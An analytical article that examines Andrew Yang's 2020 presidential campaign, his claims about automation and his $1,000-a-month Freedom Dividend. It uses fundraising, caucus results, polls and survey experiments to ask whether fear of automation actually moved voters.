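# Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign as a test of whether fear of automation moves voters

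## What Yang argued: automation, the 2016 election and $1,000 a month

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, arguing mainly that machines and software were destroying American jobs and that the government should respond by paying every adult $1,000 a month. He had never held political office. He outlasted senators and governors, raised about $41.6 million and won no delegates. His campaign is an unusually direct test of whether fear of automation displacement (losing jobs to machines or software) can mobilize voters, that is, change how they vote, donate or volunteer and not only what they tell a pollster.

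Yang grew up in upstate New York, the son of immigrants from Taiwan. He trained as a lawyer, left the law within a year, and later ran a test-preparation company that the education firm Kaplan bought in 2009. In 2011 he founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that places recent graduates with startups in cities such as Detroit, Cleveland and Baltimore. He first became interested in universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, with no test of need and no duty to work, when he read Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. He became more convinced after reading *Raising the Floor*, by the former union leader Andy Stern. At a lunch in 2017 Stern remarked that no presidential candidate supported the idea, and Yang decided to run. He filed as a candidate that November and published a campaign book, *The War on Normal People*, in April 2018.

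### From factories to truck stops

Yang began his argument with jobs that had already been lost. In *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), a Carnegie Council interview, he said that manufacturing employment had fallen from about 17 million in 2000 to 12 million in 2015, and that automation explained 80 percent of the loss. That comes to four million jobs, a figure he used consistently in his speeches, though his account of where they were lost varied. In the interview, the figure covered the whole country. In an early New York Times profile, republished by WRAL TechWire, he placed all four million in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. By a May 2019 rally, which Reason covered in *Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang Is Wrong About the Future of Work*, he had added Missouri and Iowa.

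Those states had made Donald Trump president in 2016, and Yang told the rally that Trump had won "for one simple reason", the automation of factory jobs. He also told the Times that the more manufacturing robots a district had, the more it voted for Trump. Researchers have since examined that correlation more carefully.

When he forecast job losses, Yang talked most about the country's 3.5 million truck drivers, 94 percent of them men, with an average age of 49 and little education beyond high school. He put the financial incentive to automate their work at $168 billion a year and predicted it would happen in five to ten years. Many drivers own their trucks, and he imagined them using the trucks to block highways. Retail employed one worker in ten, and he expected 30 percent of malls to close. He said call centers, fast food, insurance and accounting would follow. He used the word "robots"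 loosely. In *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, the campaign's guide to its main proposal, it covers helpdesk software and even the closing of a mall whose customers shop online.

The guide describes a third of American workers as "at risk" of losing their jobs within 12 years in one sentence, and forecasts that they will lose them in another. The campaign credited the forecast to "the smartest people in the world". The number and date match McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which the Times profile also cited, but McKinsey's researchers made a weaker claim. They estimated that up to a third of the American workforce of 2030, about 54 million people out of 166 million, might need to move into a new occupational category, and only if companies adopted automation at the fastest pace in the model. At the midpoint pace, the figure was 16 million, or about one worker in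 ten. The researchers called these scenarios, not forecasts, and concluded that with enough growth and investment, new jobs could make up for the lost ones.

Yang treated a change of occupation as the loss of a job and used only the most extreme case. He added his own claim that new jobs would not come fast enough this time. He has held to that view, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the "AI job apocalypse" was already under way.

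Two further arguments closed off the easier answers. Low unemployment was misleading, he said, because it left out people who had stopped looking for work; labor force participation stood near 63 percent, a multi-decade low. And retraining had failed. Of the workers in the main federal program for displaced factory employees, only 37 percent ended up in the field they had trained for. In a Michigan program a third of participants were still unemployed afterwards, against 40 percent of comparable workers who never enrolled. (That is a small advantage for the program, though Yang treated it as none.)

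### Robots or trade

The diagnosis was questioned after a televised debate in Westerville, Ohio, on October 15, 2019. CNN moderator Erin Burnett told the candidates that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years. She seems to have been drawing on a Brookings Institution report. Mark Muro, who co-wrote it, told NPR's *FACT CHECK* (2019) that a quarter of jobs were highly susceptible, meaning that existing technology could do at least 70 percent of their tasks. He had not predicted that those jobs would disappear.

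Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts rejected the premise and blamed "bad trade policy". Yang replied with examples that voters could see for themselves, first the self-serve kiosks in every McDonald's, grocery store and CVS, and then the truckers (Greenberg, 2019, *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?*).

The Associated Press ruled against Warren in *Fact Checking Claims From the Fourth Democratic Debate* (2019). It said economists mostly blamed automation, and cited researchers at Ball State University who attributed 88 percent of factory job losses between 2000 and 2010 to it. Several economists promptly attacked the ruling, but the Associated Press stood by its story. Melissa Kearney of the University of Maryland called the ruling incorrect in The Hill's *Warren, Yang fight over automation divides experts*. She and Katharine Abraham had reviewed the evidence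 and found that Chinese competition reduced employment more than twice as much as robots did. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that Yang was offering "an inadequate solution to an imaginary problem".

Much of the dispute is about what productivity statistics measure. The Ball State economists had estimated how many jobs disappeared because each worker produced more, and Yang's campaign treated that estimate as the number of jobs lost to automation. But Michael Hicks, one of the economists, pointed out to NPR that output per worker also rises when workers are better educated or a factory is better organized. He still thought productivity mattered much more than trade in explaining the job losses.

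Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, doubted even that. She argued that the figures, excluding the computer industry, give no evidence that productivity caused the decline. She found good evidence that trade contributed to the collapse in manufacturing employment in the 2000s, and little that automation caused it. She also noticed that the Ball State method attributed to productivity five times as many job losses in the computer industry as had actually occurred there, a result she called "absurd".

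David Autor of MIT told NPR that automation did a great deal to shrink manufacturing's share of employment over the postwar decades, but that trade was more to blame after 1999, when China gained fuller access to the American market. He and his co-authors attributed up to 40 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Others doubt that anyone can separate the two causes. Teresa Fort of Dartmouth told Greenberg that technology makes offshoring possible and that foreign competition pushes firms to automate. A Census Bureau working paper, *New Perspectives on the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, found support for both explanations but no easy way to measure how much each contributed.

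On this evidence, Yang's figure of four million jobs lost to automation looks too high for the years he named. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose estimate Reason cited against him, found that robots had eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs since 1990. Abraham and Kearney estimated about 1.1 million since 1999. Both estimates cover only industrial robots, so losses from automation in Yang's wider sense could be larger. But the study his campaign relied on supports a figure near four million only if all productivity growth counts as automation.

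Yang's forecast could be right even if his account of the past is wrong. Autor observed that no second China is waiting to join the world trading system, and automation might yet matter as much as trade or more. Yang's more immediate problem was political. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Meet Andrew Yang, Democratic Presidential Candidate*, he said he was running to show Americans that the cause of their troubles was "not immigrants or globalization but this technology". Voters in factory towns had spent the 2016 campaign hearing about bad trade deals. Yang needed them to blame technology instead, although many economists thought the evidence pointed the other way.

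### The Freedom Dividend

Yang called his UBI the Freedom Dividend. At first he offered it to Americans aged 18 to 64; the later version covered every citizen over 18, whatever their income, from January 2021. People already receiving certain benefits would have to choose between those benefits and the dividend. According to Pomerleau's analysis for the Tax Foundation think tank, *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, the dividend would replace food stamps, cash welfare, Supplemental Security Income and the nutrition program for women and infants. Social Security retirement pensions, veterans' disability payments and Social Security Disability Insurance would come on top of it, and Medicare and Medicaid would stay as they were. The dividend was therefore worth least to some of the poorest people. Someone who gave up $700 a month in benefits would gain $300, while a software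 engineer would gain the full $1,000.

Most of the new money would come from a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), half the European average. The government collects a VAT on goods and services at each stage of production. If a sawmill sells timber for $100, it owes $10. If a furniture maker turns the timber into a $300 table, he owes $20 on the $200 of value he added, and the government collects $30 in all, a tenth of the final price. Yang liked the tax because technology companies can shift or hide profits but cannot easily hide sales, and because "you cannot collect income tax from robots or software" (Yang 2020).

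Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 236 million adult citizens would have a gross cost of $2.8 trillion a year, well above the $2 trillion Yang had quoted in 2018. The campaign and the Tax Foundation differed sharply over how much of that cost the plan would cover.

| Yearly amount, in billions of dollars | Yang 2020 | Pomerleau |
|---|---|---|
| 10% VAT | 800 | 952 |
| Overlap with existing benefits | 500 to 600 | 151 |
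| Savings on health care, prisons and homelessness | 100 to 200 or more | none counted |
| Effect of economic growth on revenue | +800 to 900 | −124 |
| Taxes on high earners, capital gains, financial trades and carbon | the remainder | about 340 |

The plan nearly balances on the campaign's figures, but on Pomerleau's it covers a little less than half the dividend and falls about $1.5 trillion short every year. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about economic growth. The campaign relied on a Roosevelt Institute projection that the economy would become more than 12 percent larger, but the Times profile reported that the same institute projected a little over 2 percent if taxes paid for the dividend. At the campaign's own ratio of revenue to growth, 2 percent would bring in roughly $130 billion. Pomerleau expected the economy to shrink by 3 percent, because the new taxes would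 make work pay less. The campaign's $500 billion figure for benefits also has a problem, because Yang included disability insurance when he gave it in 2018, and the campaign later let people keep that insurance alongside the dividend.

In an interview for *Andrew Yang's universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019), Steve Fazzari of Washington University put the net cost lower, at about 3.3 percent of GDP, or some $630 billion in the $19 trillion economy that Yang used in his calculations. However, Fazzari assumed only 210 million recipients. The campaign's spokesman, S.Y. Lee, defended the cost to CBS by pointing to new revenue, lower spending on health care and prisons, and growth. Apart from the new taxes, Pomerleau had left out or reversed these items, and Lee gave no new figures for them.

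The VAT could raise prices and so reduce what the payment was worth to a household. If shops passed the whole tax on to customers and nothing were exempt, an adult would gain $12,000 a year minus 10 percent of their pre-tax spending on goods. Someone who spent $30,000 a year would gain $9,000, and someone who spent $120,000 would break even. Yang 2020 added that groceries and clothing would be exempt and that sellers would absorb part of the tax, both of which would raise the break-even point. According to the Basic Income Earth Network, Yang claimed that 85 percent of Americans would gain.

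That margin depends on the 10 percent rate, though. Pomerleau calculated that a self-funding version would need a 22 percent VAT and a dividend of $750 a month. An adult would then break even at about $41,000 of annual spending ($9,000 divided by 0.22). Under Yang's original terms, someone who gives up $700 a month in benefits breaks even at only $36,000.

Economists also disagreed about whether people would stop working. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University thought it was common sense that many would. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania had reviewed the trials and found either no effect on work or a slight reduction. Yang answered that nobody could live well on the equivalent of $6 an hour. That is a fair reply to the worry about idleness, but it also means the dividend would replace only a small part of a trucker's wage.

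### The bet on voters

Yang never set it out in these terms, but his political strategy depended on four links holding at once.

1. People believe that machines threaten jobs. Yang thought most already did, and cited a survey in which 70 percent of Americans expected technology to eliminate more jobs than it created.
2. They feel threatened themselves. An accountant may be sure that truckers are doomed and quite relaxed about accounting.
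3. They want the government to act. Even people who share the worry may want something other than cash: the Brookings researchers, in *Automation isn’t the only trend affecting workers* (2019), took automation seriously and preferred adjustment benefits for displaced workers and investment in struggling regions.
4. They choose a candidate for that reason. This is a matter of salience, the weight that voters give an issue when they decide. A Democrat who passed the first three tests could still vote on health care, or for whoever seemed likeliest to beat Trump.

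Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist, told the Times in 2018 that automation would become a more prominent issue in every election for the next 10 or 20 years, and that candidates who could speak to it would do well. Yang's campaign soon tested that prediction, but he paired his warnings about automation with a proposal to give people $1,000 a month. Voters could want the money without fearing automation, which complicated the test.

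## How far the campaign got, and who supported it

Yang did far better with donors than with voters. He raised $16.5 million in the last three months of 2019. Only Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, former Indiana mayor Pete Buttigieg, former vice president Joe Biden and Warren raised more (Burnett and Riccardi, 2020, *Andrew Yang and Michael Bennet drop out of 2020 presidential race*). Five weeks after the quarter ended, he finished sixth in Iowa with 5 percent, and he dropped out eight days later.

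### Money, polls and debates

His fundraising grew in every quarter of 2019, and the campaign's count of donors rose with it.

| Period | Raised | Donors to date |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2019 | $1.7 million | 65,000 (March 11) |
| April to June 2019 | $2.8 million | 130,000 (June 28) |
| July to September 2019 | $10 million | 200,000 (August 15) |
| October to December 2019 | $16.5 million | over 300,000 (November 30) |
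| January 2020 | $6.7 million | no figure |

The final fundraising total of about $41.6 million includes roughly $1.8 million that outside groups raised. Most gifts were small. The average was $17.92 in the first quarter and about $30 in the third.

Getting 300,000 people to donate to a campaign is a form of mobilization, but a donor might simply want to keep an interesting candidate on television. The Democratic National Committee's debate rules required candidates to have a minimum number of donors as well as support in the polls, and the Center for Public Integrity described how the rules pushed candidates to beg for donations as small as $1. Joshua Kaipo Bader, a security guard in Honolulu who had already given to Yang three times, said in The Atlantic's *What Yang Voters Really Want* (2019) that he was "a Bernie supporter, 100 percent".

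Yang's polling never matched his fundraising. His national average in December 2019 was about 2.6 percent. In late January, about 4 percent of the Democratic primary voters in Morning Consult's tracking poll (735 of 17,836) named him as their first choice. At his best he ranked around sixth in a field that once had more than twenty candidates, which was enough to get him into all six debates of 2019. He missed the January 14 debate in Iowa because he had too few qualifying polls, but returned for the February 7 debate in New Hampshire.

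### Iowa and New Hampshire

On February 3, 2020, Iowa Democrats met in more than 1,700 local caucuses and sorted themselves into groups by candidate. The party's first count of these groups was called the first alignment. At most caucuses, a group needed at least 15 percent of the people present to be viable, and at the smallest it needed more. Supporters of a candidate who fell short could join a larger group, combine with another small group to become viable, or go home. The party's second count, the final alignment, decided how many delegates each candidate earned.

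Yang had 8,914 supporters at the first alignment, or 5.1 percent. At the final alignment he had 1,758, or 1.0 percent.

A typical precinct meeting drew about 100 people. At his statewide average, Yang would have had five of them, and he needed fifteen. His 8,914 supporters were spread thinly across the state, and he lost four out of five of their votes. If they had all lived in a fifth of the precincts, they would have made up a quarter of each meeting there, and he would have kept nearly all their votes. He won no delegates to the national convention, for which a candidate needed 15 percent statewide or in one congressional district. A purely proportional system would have given him about two of Iowa's 41.

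The 5.1 percent is therefore the better measure of how many people he persuaded. It was higher than the 3 percent he had in a New York Times/Siena College (2020) poll two weeks earlier, but he had spent most of January in the state and told voters his finish would "shock the world".

New Hampshire's primary on February 11 had no second count to shrink Yang's vote, but he still did worse than in Iowa's first count. He received 8,318 votes, or 2.8 percent, and again won no delegates. His campaign had already laid off 130 people after Iowa. On the night of the primary, he told supporters "I am the math guy" and said the numbers showed he would not win, according to Michigan Public's *Tech Entrepreneur Andrew Yang Drops Out Of 2020 Presidential Race*.

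### The Yang Gang

Yang's supporters, who called themselves the Yang Gang, were young and mostly male. FiveThirtyEight, the polling analysis site, calculated in December 2019 that 74 percent of them were under 45. Morning Consult's *How Young, Social Media-Savvy Voters Carried Andrew Yang to Iowa* (2020) put the figure at 71 percent, against 42 percent of all Democratic primary voters. Men made up 58 percent of his supporters and 48 percent of Sanders's. Sixty percent of Yang's supporters were on Twitter, compared with 46 percent of primary voters overall.

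Young voters were Yang's best age group, but in Iowa he still finished far behind Bernie Sanders among them. Yang won 10 percent of caucusgoers under 30 and Sanders won 48 percent, according to the entrance poll in CIRCLE's *Young People Make Up Historic Share of Iowa Caucusgoers, Boost Bernie Sanders*. CIRCLE, a center at Tufts University that studies young voters, also reported that Yang came third among young people in New Hampshire, with 7 percent.

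He also drew people who were only loosely attached to the Democratic Party. Shaw (2019), in *Wealthy, White, and Over 50*, matched voter files to donors who had given more than $200. More of Yang's matched donors were independents, conservatives or people with no party than were registered with liberal parties, though the same was true of seven other candidates. Yang got a larger share of his money from donors aged 18 to 34 than any other candidate did. In Iowa he won 7 percent of moderates and 2 percent of people who called themselves very liberal.

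The Atlantic cited an Ipsos/FiveThirtyEight poll in which 57 percent of Yang's backers were also considering Sanders, while only 16 percent of potential Sanders voters were considering Yang.

### Whether fear for jobs drove his support

If people backed Yang because machines threatened their work, his support should have been highest among the workers he talked about. The best source for checking this is the Fox News Voter Analysis, a survey of about 3,000 Iowa caucusgoers that NORC at the University of Chicago conducted with the Associated Press.

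| Iowa caucusgoers | Closer to the workers Yang described | Further from them |
|---|---|---|
| Education | No college degree: 5% | College degree: 5% |
| Household income | Under $25,000: 4% | $100,000 or more: 6% |
| Family finances | Falling behind: 3% | Getting ahead: 7% |
| Home | Small town or rural: 4% | Urban or suburban: 6% |

Gaps of a point or two could be chance, but none of these comparisons suggests that fear of automation drew voters to Yang. He did clearly better among people who were getting ahead financially than among those falling behind. Sanders had the pattern Yang was hoping for, with the support of 33 percent of people who were falling behind and 18 percent of those getting ahead.

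The one exception was among caucusgoers under 45, where Yang took 11 percent of those without a degree and 6 percent of those with one. Some of those without a degree were probably students who had not graduated yet, and a college student is a poor proxy for a 49-year-old trucker. Among caucusgoers over 45 without a degree, who were much closer to the truckers Yang talked about, he got 2 percent.

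Data on occupations exist only for donors, and they show the same pattern. Tonello's *Small donor data reveals who's backing the Democratic candidates* reports political scientist David Waldron's comparison of campaign filings with census data. Sanders received between 55 and 60 percent of donations from truck drivers, fast-food workers and bartenders, about twice his 27 percent share of all donations. Yang had imagined truck drivers blocking highways, but those who gave to a Democrat mostly gave to someone else.

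Yang did better with the people who write the software. By The Guardian's *Tech workers favor Sanders and Warren as leftist duo outraise centrist rivals*, 850 software engineers had given him $370,000 by the end of September 2019, which put him third behind Sanders and Warren. Fortune (2019) counted engineers among his biggest givers. That is true as far as it goes, but $370,000 was only about 2.5 percent of what he had raised by then. (Campaigns do not have to identify donors who give $200 or less, so the real share may have been larger.)

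Nobody appears to have published a county-by-county comparison of Yang's vote with automation risk, or a survey of his voters' occupations. The closest available evidence is a tracker by Indeed Hiring Lab (2020), the research arm of the job site, which compared county results with automation risk through Super Tuesday on March 3. Biden's margin was widest where more jobs were at risk. Yang had left the race three weeks before Super Tuesday, so the tracker can't measure his appeal, but it suggests that voters in those places were comfortable with a candidate who rarely talked about automation.

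A comparison by race also counts against the idea that fear of automation drove Yang's support. For GenForward's *Politics Towards the 2020 Election by Race and Ethnicity* (2019), University of Chicago researchers interviewed 2,994 adults aged 18 to 36 that autumn and asked how worried they were about keeping a job or finding a good one.

| Young adults | At least somewhat worried about jobs | Supported Yang |
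|---|---|---|
| Latino | 58% | 4% |
| Black | 55% | 4% |
| Asian American | 54% | 14% |
| White | 39% | 6% |

White young adults worried least about work, yet they preferred Yang slightly more than Black and Latino young adults did. Worry about work was common in groups where few people supported Yang, but group averages cannot show whether the people who worried within each group were the ones who liked him.

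Yang did better among voters who cared most about the economy. In Iowa he won 15 percent of people who named the economy and jobs as the most important issue facing the country, and 3 percent of those who named health care. By a rough calculation from the same figures, economy voters supplied about two-fifths of his total. In Morning Consult's national tracking, 32 percent of his supporters put the economy first, against 22 percent of all primary voters. So something in his economic message attracted people. But "the economy and jobs" covers wages, prices and taxes as well as automation, and some of his supporters may have learned to rank it first by listening to him.

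Voters who put the economy first were also few, which was a problem for Yang however persuasive his argument was. Only 14 percent of Iowa caucusgoers put the economy and jobs first, while 38 percent chose health care and 28 percent climate change. In New Hampshire, about one voter in ten named the economy, according to the Inquirer's *New Hampshire Democrats angry, seek alternative to Trump*.

The supporters The Atlantic interviewed help explain how people could accept Yang's argument without being afraid for themselves. Trami Pham, a data scientist in Virginia, was building chatbots that she expected to replace call-center workers. She thought automation was "something that we need to address", though it did not threaten her own job. AJ Sutton, an attorney, admired how Yang had thought through the country's problems. No one in the article described losing a job to a machine or expecting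 to. A handful of enthusiasts, several of them from one trivia night near Washington, cannot represent all of Yang's supporters, but they fit the Iowa figures well. Much of his support seems to have come from people who believed automation would hurt others.

### The money, the outsider and the internet

Yang's other selling points, most obviously a basic income of $1,000 a month, could have won him the same votes. John Michael Haas, a fitness instructor in Fort Worth, told The Atlantic that the basic income had "hooked me first". He was thinking of his mother, who had cared for his sick grandparents, and of the children he and his wife wanted, rather than of automation.

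Yang tested the appeal of cash directly. At the September 2019 debate he promised to give ten families $1,000 a month for a year, and more than 450,000 people entered the draw by giving their email addresses. Over 90 percent of the addresses were new to the campaign, which also raised $1 million in 72 hours. However, people could enter the free draw for $12,000 without any political commitment. If money had been the main attraction, poorer voters should have been the keenest, but the Iowa figures on income and family finances count against this explanation as much as they count against fear of automation. Those figures may partly reflect the dividend's design, which offered the least to people who already received benefits.

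The evidence for his appeal as an outsider is stronger. Yang won 24 percent of the Iowans who said the right experience was not important in a nominee, and 4 percent of everyone else. The first group made up 7 percent of caucusgoers but gave him about a third of his support. He also did better among first-time caucusgoers (7 percent) than among people who had voted in a caucus or primary before (4 percent), and better among those who thought impeaching Trump had not been worth it (12 percent) than among those who thought it had (3 percent). The gap on experience exaggerates his outsider appeal, because people who have already chosen a candidate without experience will naturally tell a pollster that experience does not matter. The other gaps are harder to explain that way, and suggest that he appealed to voters with weak ties to the party and its quarrels.

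Podcasts and online forums brought many of these people in. Yang had been making the same argument for more than a year without much effect. In February 2019 he took it to a new audience on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast, and by March 11 he had the 65,000 donors he needed for the first debate. The campaign was then more successful at attracting attention online than at anything else. On the night of the January 2020 debate, for which he had not qualified, he was still the fourth most-tweeted-about politician, according to Caplin News.

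The automation argument may still have drawn supporters, since Rogan's listeners heard two hours of it. But his audience, like Yang's voters, was young, male and online, and a candidate with the same manner and a different idea might have attracted much of it. Eric Huynh, Pham's fiancé, who had also found Yang through Rogan, told The Atlantic that some people simply like underdogs.

Asian American identity mattered more for Yang's fundraising than for his vote. He received about $1.42 million from Asian Americans in the third quarter of 2019, according to AAPI Data research cited in NBC News' *Andrew Yang now leading in Asian American donations among Democratic candidates*. That was about a seventh of the money he raised that quarter. AsAmNews reported that Biden came second, with $845,671. Christine Chen, who runs the civic group APIAVote, said in an interview broadcast by WRVO (2020) that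 Yang had brought in young donors her field had never seen.

Asian American voters were less enthusiastic at first. AAPI Data and the polling organization PRRI surveyed 2,468 eligible Asian American and Pacific Islander voters in California in the summer of 2019, and over 60 percent had no opinion of Yang or had not heard enough about him. Chinese Americans rated Biden more favorably than Yang. Yang's standing rose later. In a Siena College post-mortem on the campaign, Coderre and Noeldechen credited him with about 19 percent of the Asian American primary electorate, several times his share among Democrats in general. In Iowa, however, about seven in ten of his supporters were white, so shared ethnic identity cannot explain most of his vote there.

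### What held him back

Yang's supporters blamed the media rather than his message for the campaign's failure, and they had a case. He spoke less than any other candidate in five of the six debates of 2019, and for about 46 minutes in total across all six. In June the moderators asked him two questions and he spoke for under three minutes. In November they took more than half an hour to call on him. A Business Insider analysis compared speaking time with polling and found that Yang's time fell furthest short of what his polling warranted.

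Yang had 2,065 mentions on television news in 2019, while Biden, Warren and Sanders averaged 43,331, about 21 times as many, according to mitú's *After Andrew Yang’s Wife Comes Out With Her #MeToo Story*. Biden and Sanders led him in the polls by only about six or seven to one in January 2020, but he had polled lower for much of 2019, which gave producers less reason to book him.

More exposure helped Yang's image. After the December debate, his favorable rating among likely Democratic primary voters rose seven points to 47 percent, with 13 percent unfavorable, according to AsAmNews' *Andrew Yang’s favorability ratings move him ahead of Buttigieg*. The other 40 percent had no view or did not know him.

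Obscurity is a much weaker explanation for Yang's low vote in Iowa, where most people polled knew and liked him. He held 78 events there in January alone, and Change Research (2020) polled Iowans at the end of the month. Sixty-three percent viewed him favorably and 25 percent were neutral. At most 4 percent can have said they had never heard of him. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had a slightly lower favorable rating, 60 percent, but received more than twice his vote.

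One reason was that most caucusgoers put beating Trump first. In the entrance polls by Edison Research, 61 percent preferred a candidate who could beat him to one who agreed with them on the issues. That was a disadvantage for any candidate running on an idea, especially one who had never held office. Yang did better among the few caucusgoers who called beating Trump only somewhat important, winning 9 percent of them compared with 4 percent of those who called it very important. But even if every caucusgoer had voted like the first group, he would have been well below the viability threshold.

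His organization was also weak. Coderre and Noeldechen reported that most of his staff had no political experience, and quoted a former employee who said senior leaders "didn't really know what they were doing". The campaign collected about three times the signatures it needed for the Ohio primary but lost its place on the ballot because the petitions lacked the required statement of candidacy. Yang had said that automation in four states, including Ohio, made Trump president, and he withdrew before any of the four voted.

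## What surveys and experiments show about fear of automation and political choice

Yang's election results cannot show how much of his support came from fear of automation rather than from the appeal of $1,000 a month or of Yang himself. Surveys and experiments can separate these influences better, because researchers choose the questions and, in an experiment, what each participant hears. Yang's strategy depended on voters believing in the threat, feeling it personally, wanting the government to act and choosing a candidate for that reason. Most of the studies measure opinions rather than votes, so they test the first three steps much better than the fourth.

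### Worry about other people's jobs

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own job prospects.

*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) reports a spring 2022 survey of 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54. On average, they put their chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years, or of failing to find one, at 35 percent. Workers in the kinds of jobs Yang talked about were more pessimistic, averaging 47 percent in food service and nearly as much in transport. People who had not finished high school put the chance at 56 percent, and college graduates put it at 32 percent.

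So the second link may have been stronger among truckers and fast-food workers than Yang's poor showing with them suggests. But someone can estimate the risk at 50% and still rarely think about it. These answers also date from two years after his campaign, with a pandemic in between.

### Support for a basic income

A 2020 Pew Research Center survey, cited in *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?* (Yeung 2022), found that 72 percent of liberals favored universal basic income, Yang's main policy, and 84 percent of conservatives opposed it. Yet in Iowa, Yang won only 2 percent of caucusgoers who called themselves very liberal. Agreeing with him about basic income was not enough to make them choose him over candidates they liked better.

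Yeung also tested whether different wording could win over conservatives. He described UBI to some Americans as a way to equalize opportunity and encourage self-reliance, and to others as a way to shrink bureaucracy. Conservatives stayed strongly opposed after reading either description and gave the same reasons as before. Many had never heard of UBI but still associated it with the Democratic Party. Since arguments written for conservatives did so little, a patriotic name like the Freedom Dividend probably could not do much either.

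Some evidence links fear of automation to support for UBI. Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski (2025), in *Automation and Support for a Universal Basic Income*, analyzed a Pew survey and found that people who had heard more about automation were more anxious about it, and that anxious people were more likely to support UBI. The link between awareness and anxiety was stronger among people with lower incomes and less education.

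A single survey cannot show whether anxiety about automation or support for a basic income came first. People who already want a basic income may follow news about automation because it supports their case. Even if anxiety leads poorer people to support a basic income, it did not lead them to back Yang, who did no better in Iowa among poor caucusgoers than among rich ones. Either they did not connect the policy with him or they cared more about something else.

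### Telling people about the threat

Fear of automation and policy views may also be correlated because a third factor, such as insecure work, influences both. In survey experiments, researchers avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups different information, so any systematic difference in their later answers comes from the information.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments on whether learning about automation changes people's policy views, and published the results in 2019, while Yang was campaigning. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, people did not change their views on trade and immigration after learning that automation was the bigger risk to jobs. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) quotes Zhang as saying that the information also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

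*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reports that the information Zhang's participants read corrected their beliefs about the threat to American jobs, so they had not simply ignored it. Golin and Rauh call Zhang's results on policy inconclusive, which is fair because an experiment can miss a small effect.

Ladreit, then a doctoral student at Bocconi University, surveyed 2,977 Americans in 2022. They read a short news story about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workforce. One group learned that machines would replace the workers, while a control group read a similar story that gave no cause. (A third group read the machine story after a text about how effective American government is.)

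Reading a story that blamed machines made no significant difference to support for social programs, for taxing and regulating firms, or for tariffs and immigration limits. Its readers became more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers, but not about its effect on their own jobs. About 40 percent of them thought firms were justified in replacing people with robots, compared with 36 percent in the control group.

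Because both groups read about layoffs, the experiment tests only whether people react differently when machines are the cause. Nearly three-quarters of the control group already supported retraining and financial help for the workers, so support had limited room to rise. Even so, Yang's central argument was that machines made this wave of job losses different, and these readers did not react differently to layoffs caused by machines.

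Golin and Rauh got a stronger reaction by telling workers about their own occupations. Half of their sample received no information. The other half saw their own guess of their automation risk next to the average risk that people in similar jobs had reported in a 2020 survey. Some workers had guessed higher than this average and others lower.

Workers who saw a risk at least 50 points above their guess wanted an average income tax rate about 4 points higher and rated their chance of joining a union 9 points higher. The basic income they thought everyone should receive rose by 77 log points, which means it slightly more than doubled. (The researchers' formula gives heavy weight to anyone who moves from wanting no payment to wanting a small one, so the typical change was probably smaller.)

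Few people get news that bad. Across the whole sample, each 10 points of bad news raised an index of support for redistribution by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Bad news did not clearly move workers towards either party. But a gap of 100 points made them about 5 percentage points more likely to say they would not vote, which is a concern for a candidate who hopes to mobilize frightened workers.

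The two working papers' results probably differ because Golin and Rauh told people about their own risk of losing their jobs, while Ladreit's readers learned about strangers in a food factory. That cannot be the full explanation, because Ladreit reports that Zhang also told people their own risk and found no change in their views on redistribution. Average results can also hide opposite changes among different people. When Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific evidence about automation, people became less concerned, and their demand for government policies rose or fell depending on what they had believed before.

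### Candidates who promise protection

Unlike these experiments, *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) presented people with candidates, and its design comes closest to Yang's situation. Participants in ten countries saw excerpts from candidates' speeches promising to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Some versions added populist language, and others added both populist and ethno-nationalist language.

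People were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from the other two shocks, but every version of the speech appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. Yang therefore had a potential audience, though a candidate who promised protection from offshoring started with a larger one. Participants read each speech on its own, with no rival candidate talking about health care or beating Trump.

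Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko studied whether American candidates gain support by prioritizing jobs or the economy. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, doing so did not necessarily win support, regardless of how aware voters were of a threat to their own work. The Democrats' reputation for supporting workers and the unemployed also mattered little to people more exposed to automation. These results suggest that the fourth link was the weak one.

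### Robots and the Trump vote

Yang's claim that districts with more factory robots voted more heavily for Trump broadly matches what researchers have found. Ladreit cites work by Frey and colleagues (2018), among others, as evidence that automation increases support for right-wing populists and for limits on trade and immigration. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar conclusion about robots from a review of the field, Gallego and Kurer's *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2022).

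Golin and Rauh note that much of this research compares total votes in places or periods with more and less automation. Such comparisons can support Yang's claim about districts, but not his claim that automation was the "one simple reason" Trump won. They can't show who changed their vote either, since a district may swing because displaced workers switch parties or because their neighbors do as they watch the town decline. Researchers also have to separate the effects of robots from those of Chinese competition, which hit many of the same factories.

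Robots could have helped Trump even if no one was afraid of them. *Misattributed blame*, a paper on attitudes toward globalization, argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause. A worker made less secure by automation may turn against trade instead.

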